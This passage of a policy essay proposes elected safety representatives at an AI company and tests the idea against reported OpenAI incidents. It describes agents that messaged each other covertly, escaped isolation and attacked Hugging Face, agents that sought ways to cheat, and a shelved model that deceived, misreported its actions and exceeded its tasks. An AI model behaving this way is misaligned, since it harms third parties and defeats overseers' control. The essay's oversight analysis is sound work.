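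The safety group's members also have reasons to want representatives. By August 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people with past safety roles had all recently left, according to Axios. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but the company chooses who replaces a safety leader, whereas the voters would choose who replaces a representative. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and representatives could at least insist on an answer.

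### Secrets, clearances, rivals and borders

Representatives at Larkfield need much less secret information than managers may fear. They can find out whether a promised test took place without knowing how the model works. All 24 see test results and the log, and all sign the same kind of confidentiality agreement that American refineries may ask workers who see trade secrets to sign. The six on the committee can see more. When the danger lies in the design itself, as with models that hide their reasoning, two representatives from the training group read the details and tell the others only whether they are worried.

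Representatives will be obvious suspects after any leak, because they read sensitive documents as part of their job. Larkfield's security staff must therefore ask the panel before examining a representative's files or phone, and give their reasons in writing.

Military work is harder to fit into the scheme. The government decides who gets a security clearance, and the United States generally clears only its own citizens, although many AI researchers are foreign. People on Larkfield's classified projects elect a representative from those already cleared, who can take concerns only to a cleared member of the panel. If the government refuses to clear any member, the stop rule cannot cover that work, because nobody could rule on a stop. The representative could then go only to the government's inspectors.

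Competition law poses little obstacle while representatives act inside one company, but it could become an obstacle if Larkfield's representatives agreed with a rival's to delay both companies' models. Larkfield pays its representatives for their time and gave them the power to delay a launch, so a court could see this as an agreement between the companies rather than among workers. Larkfield's representatives may discuss published incidents and safety methods with colleagues elsewhere, but not launch dates, prices or plans to stop work.

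A less obvious problem is American labour law, which bars an employer from dominating or financing an employee organisation that negotiates with it over working conditions. Congress introduced the ban in 1935 to stop sham unions. In 1993 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the chemical company DuPont had broken it with committees on safety and fitness at a New Jersey plant. A Larkfield committee that dealt with exhaustion before launches might be illegal for the same reason. Larkfield's lawyers would probably want the committee to discuss only dangers to the public, which do not count as working conditions.

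Larkfield has 1,500 employees in the United States, 350 in Britain and 150 in the European Union. Two representatives in London can stop a training run on chips in Texas, which a British inspector could not do. The contract gives everyone the same powers, but their legal protection depends on where they work. A researcher in Dublin who reports a breach of the EU's AI Act can rely on a directive, while a colleague in Texas may have only Larkfield's promise.

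### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Agents that should have been working separately and offline began leaving each other messages on an internal service, found a way onto the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Larkfield's rules would have created several chances to intervene.

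| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What Larkfield's rules would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An entry in the log, which any representative could question |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents doing the same during a hacking test, and advised that stopping the test was not required | Anyone working on the test could have stopped it for 12 hours |
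| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and let tests resume | The committee could have insisted on monitoring before the restart |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and attacked Hugging Face | Very little, since nobody at OpenAI had noticed |
| 19–25 July | OpenAI noticed, stopped the test and, by 25 July, all use of the main model involved | Two representatives could have paused that model's training on the first severe alert |

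The restart on 7 July is the strongest case for representatives. A team had seen the messages in May, and staff had connected them to a hacking test on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Information had failed to pass between groups of staff, much as it did at the shift change on Piper Alpha. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. With a log open to 24 people, someone would have had a good chance of connecting the entries.

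It would not have guaranteed that outcome. The staff who advised against stopping on 27 June knew more about the test than a representative would have, and a representative might well have agreed with them. Even if someone had stopped the test, Larkfield's panel might have let it resume for the same reason OpenAI did, which was that staff had closed the route the agents were known to have used. The agents found another route the next day.

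The panel would have prevented more by requiring monitoring before the restart. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not of those in this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning how the attack happened. But an ordinary employee could have noticed in June that these agents weren't being monitored, without knowing that an attack was coming, and under Larkfield's rule that gap is enough to stop a training run.

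Representatives might also have questioned the test itself. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Someone on the testing team could have asked why the company kept setting tasks that might be impossible, and what the agents did when they failed. Before July, though, these questions would have sounded like a complaint about the quality of the test.

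The comparison favors Larkfield's rules because they were designed after the incident. The rule on messages between agents fits the events of July 2026 but may not cover the next incident. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, and Forlini (2026) reported that the company's new procedures cover both training runs and evaluations. An elected representative would therefore add less at OpenAI now than one would have in June.

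Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any employee wanted to stop the test on 27 June. The investigation by METR and the research group Redwood covered how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI responded. The parties agreed on seven questions in advance. OpenAI set the dates to examine and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls in drafting the report, although it stood by its conclusions. A safety representative could have asked the staff involved without needing an invitation from OpenAI.

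### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the plan in late September after its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which she did not name in that coverage.

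The company's ordinary process worked, and an elected representative would have added almost nothing to the decision. Under Larkfield's rules, the two poor results would have been a reason to delay the launch, but management had already decided to delay it.

Representatives would have been more useful after the model was shelved, because a company's own staff may still be able to use a shelved model. At Larkfield a representative could ask who was still using it, with what tools, and whether monitoring was on. When managers proposed a new launch date, the representative could compare the new results with the old ones. Jain said that making the model more persistent on difficult tasks also made it more likely to exceed its authority. Commercial pressure will favour persistence, because customers notice when a model gives up but may never notice when it exceeds its authority.

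Larkfield's release rule might have mattered more for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two previous ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint. If OpenAI had those results before the launch, Larkfield's rule would have required a written justification, and four representatives could have delayed the launch until OpenAI wrote one. OpenAI might have had a good justification, since companies add protections to the models they sell that such tests may leave out.

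Outsiders cannot tell how much safety alone explained the decision on GPT-6.1. The decision followed a summer of security incidents and came days after OpenAI had paused its most capable models. In a quieter year, OpenAI might have launched the model with the same test results.

### A danger with no sign

Neither case shows how to handle a danger that produces no alert and no failed test. Suppose AI agents led 5% of Larkfield's research in January and 30% in July. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, but one engineer thinks the company will soon be unable to check its own models. Another replies that the agents find more mistakes than people ever did.

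OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it presents the August pause as proof. But the company decides what is unacceptable, and that pause followed an attack on another company. Speeding up AI research may not cause such an obvious event until it is too late to respond.

Larkfield's stop rule would not help here. Without a sign, representatives have no grounds to call a stop, and a panel member could not settle the engineers' disagreement in 24 hours. Giving representatives a wider power to stop work would let two employees act on a theory that many of their colleagues reject.

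Representatives could do more by asking for a numerical threshold when the company consults them on its safety framework. For example, suppose that agents make 10,000 changes a month to the software that trains and monitors models, and that people have time to review 3,000 of them properly, or 30%. If the agents' output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 15%. The framework could bar Larkfield from giving agents new kinds of work once the share drops below 20%, until the committee has looked at the reasons. The choice of 20% would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone could see the share falling, and the argument about it would happen before anyone was under pressure to finish a run.

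Representatives could also survey staff anonymously, as Norway's regulator surveys offshore workers every two years, and ask how often they had approved work they did not understand. AI changes faster than drilling, so Larkfield's survey would run every six months. Managers would find a rising figure hard to dismiss, as long as enough people replied. The figure would also be harder to manipulate than a measure produced by Larkfield's own models.

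Larkfield could not learn from any of this whether slowing down made the world safer. A rival might use the time to overtake it, and representatives at one company could not detect or prevent that. If managers refuse to put a number in the framework, Larkfield has to publish the representatives' objection beside its reply, but the scheme gives the representatives no further power.
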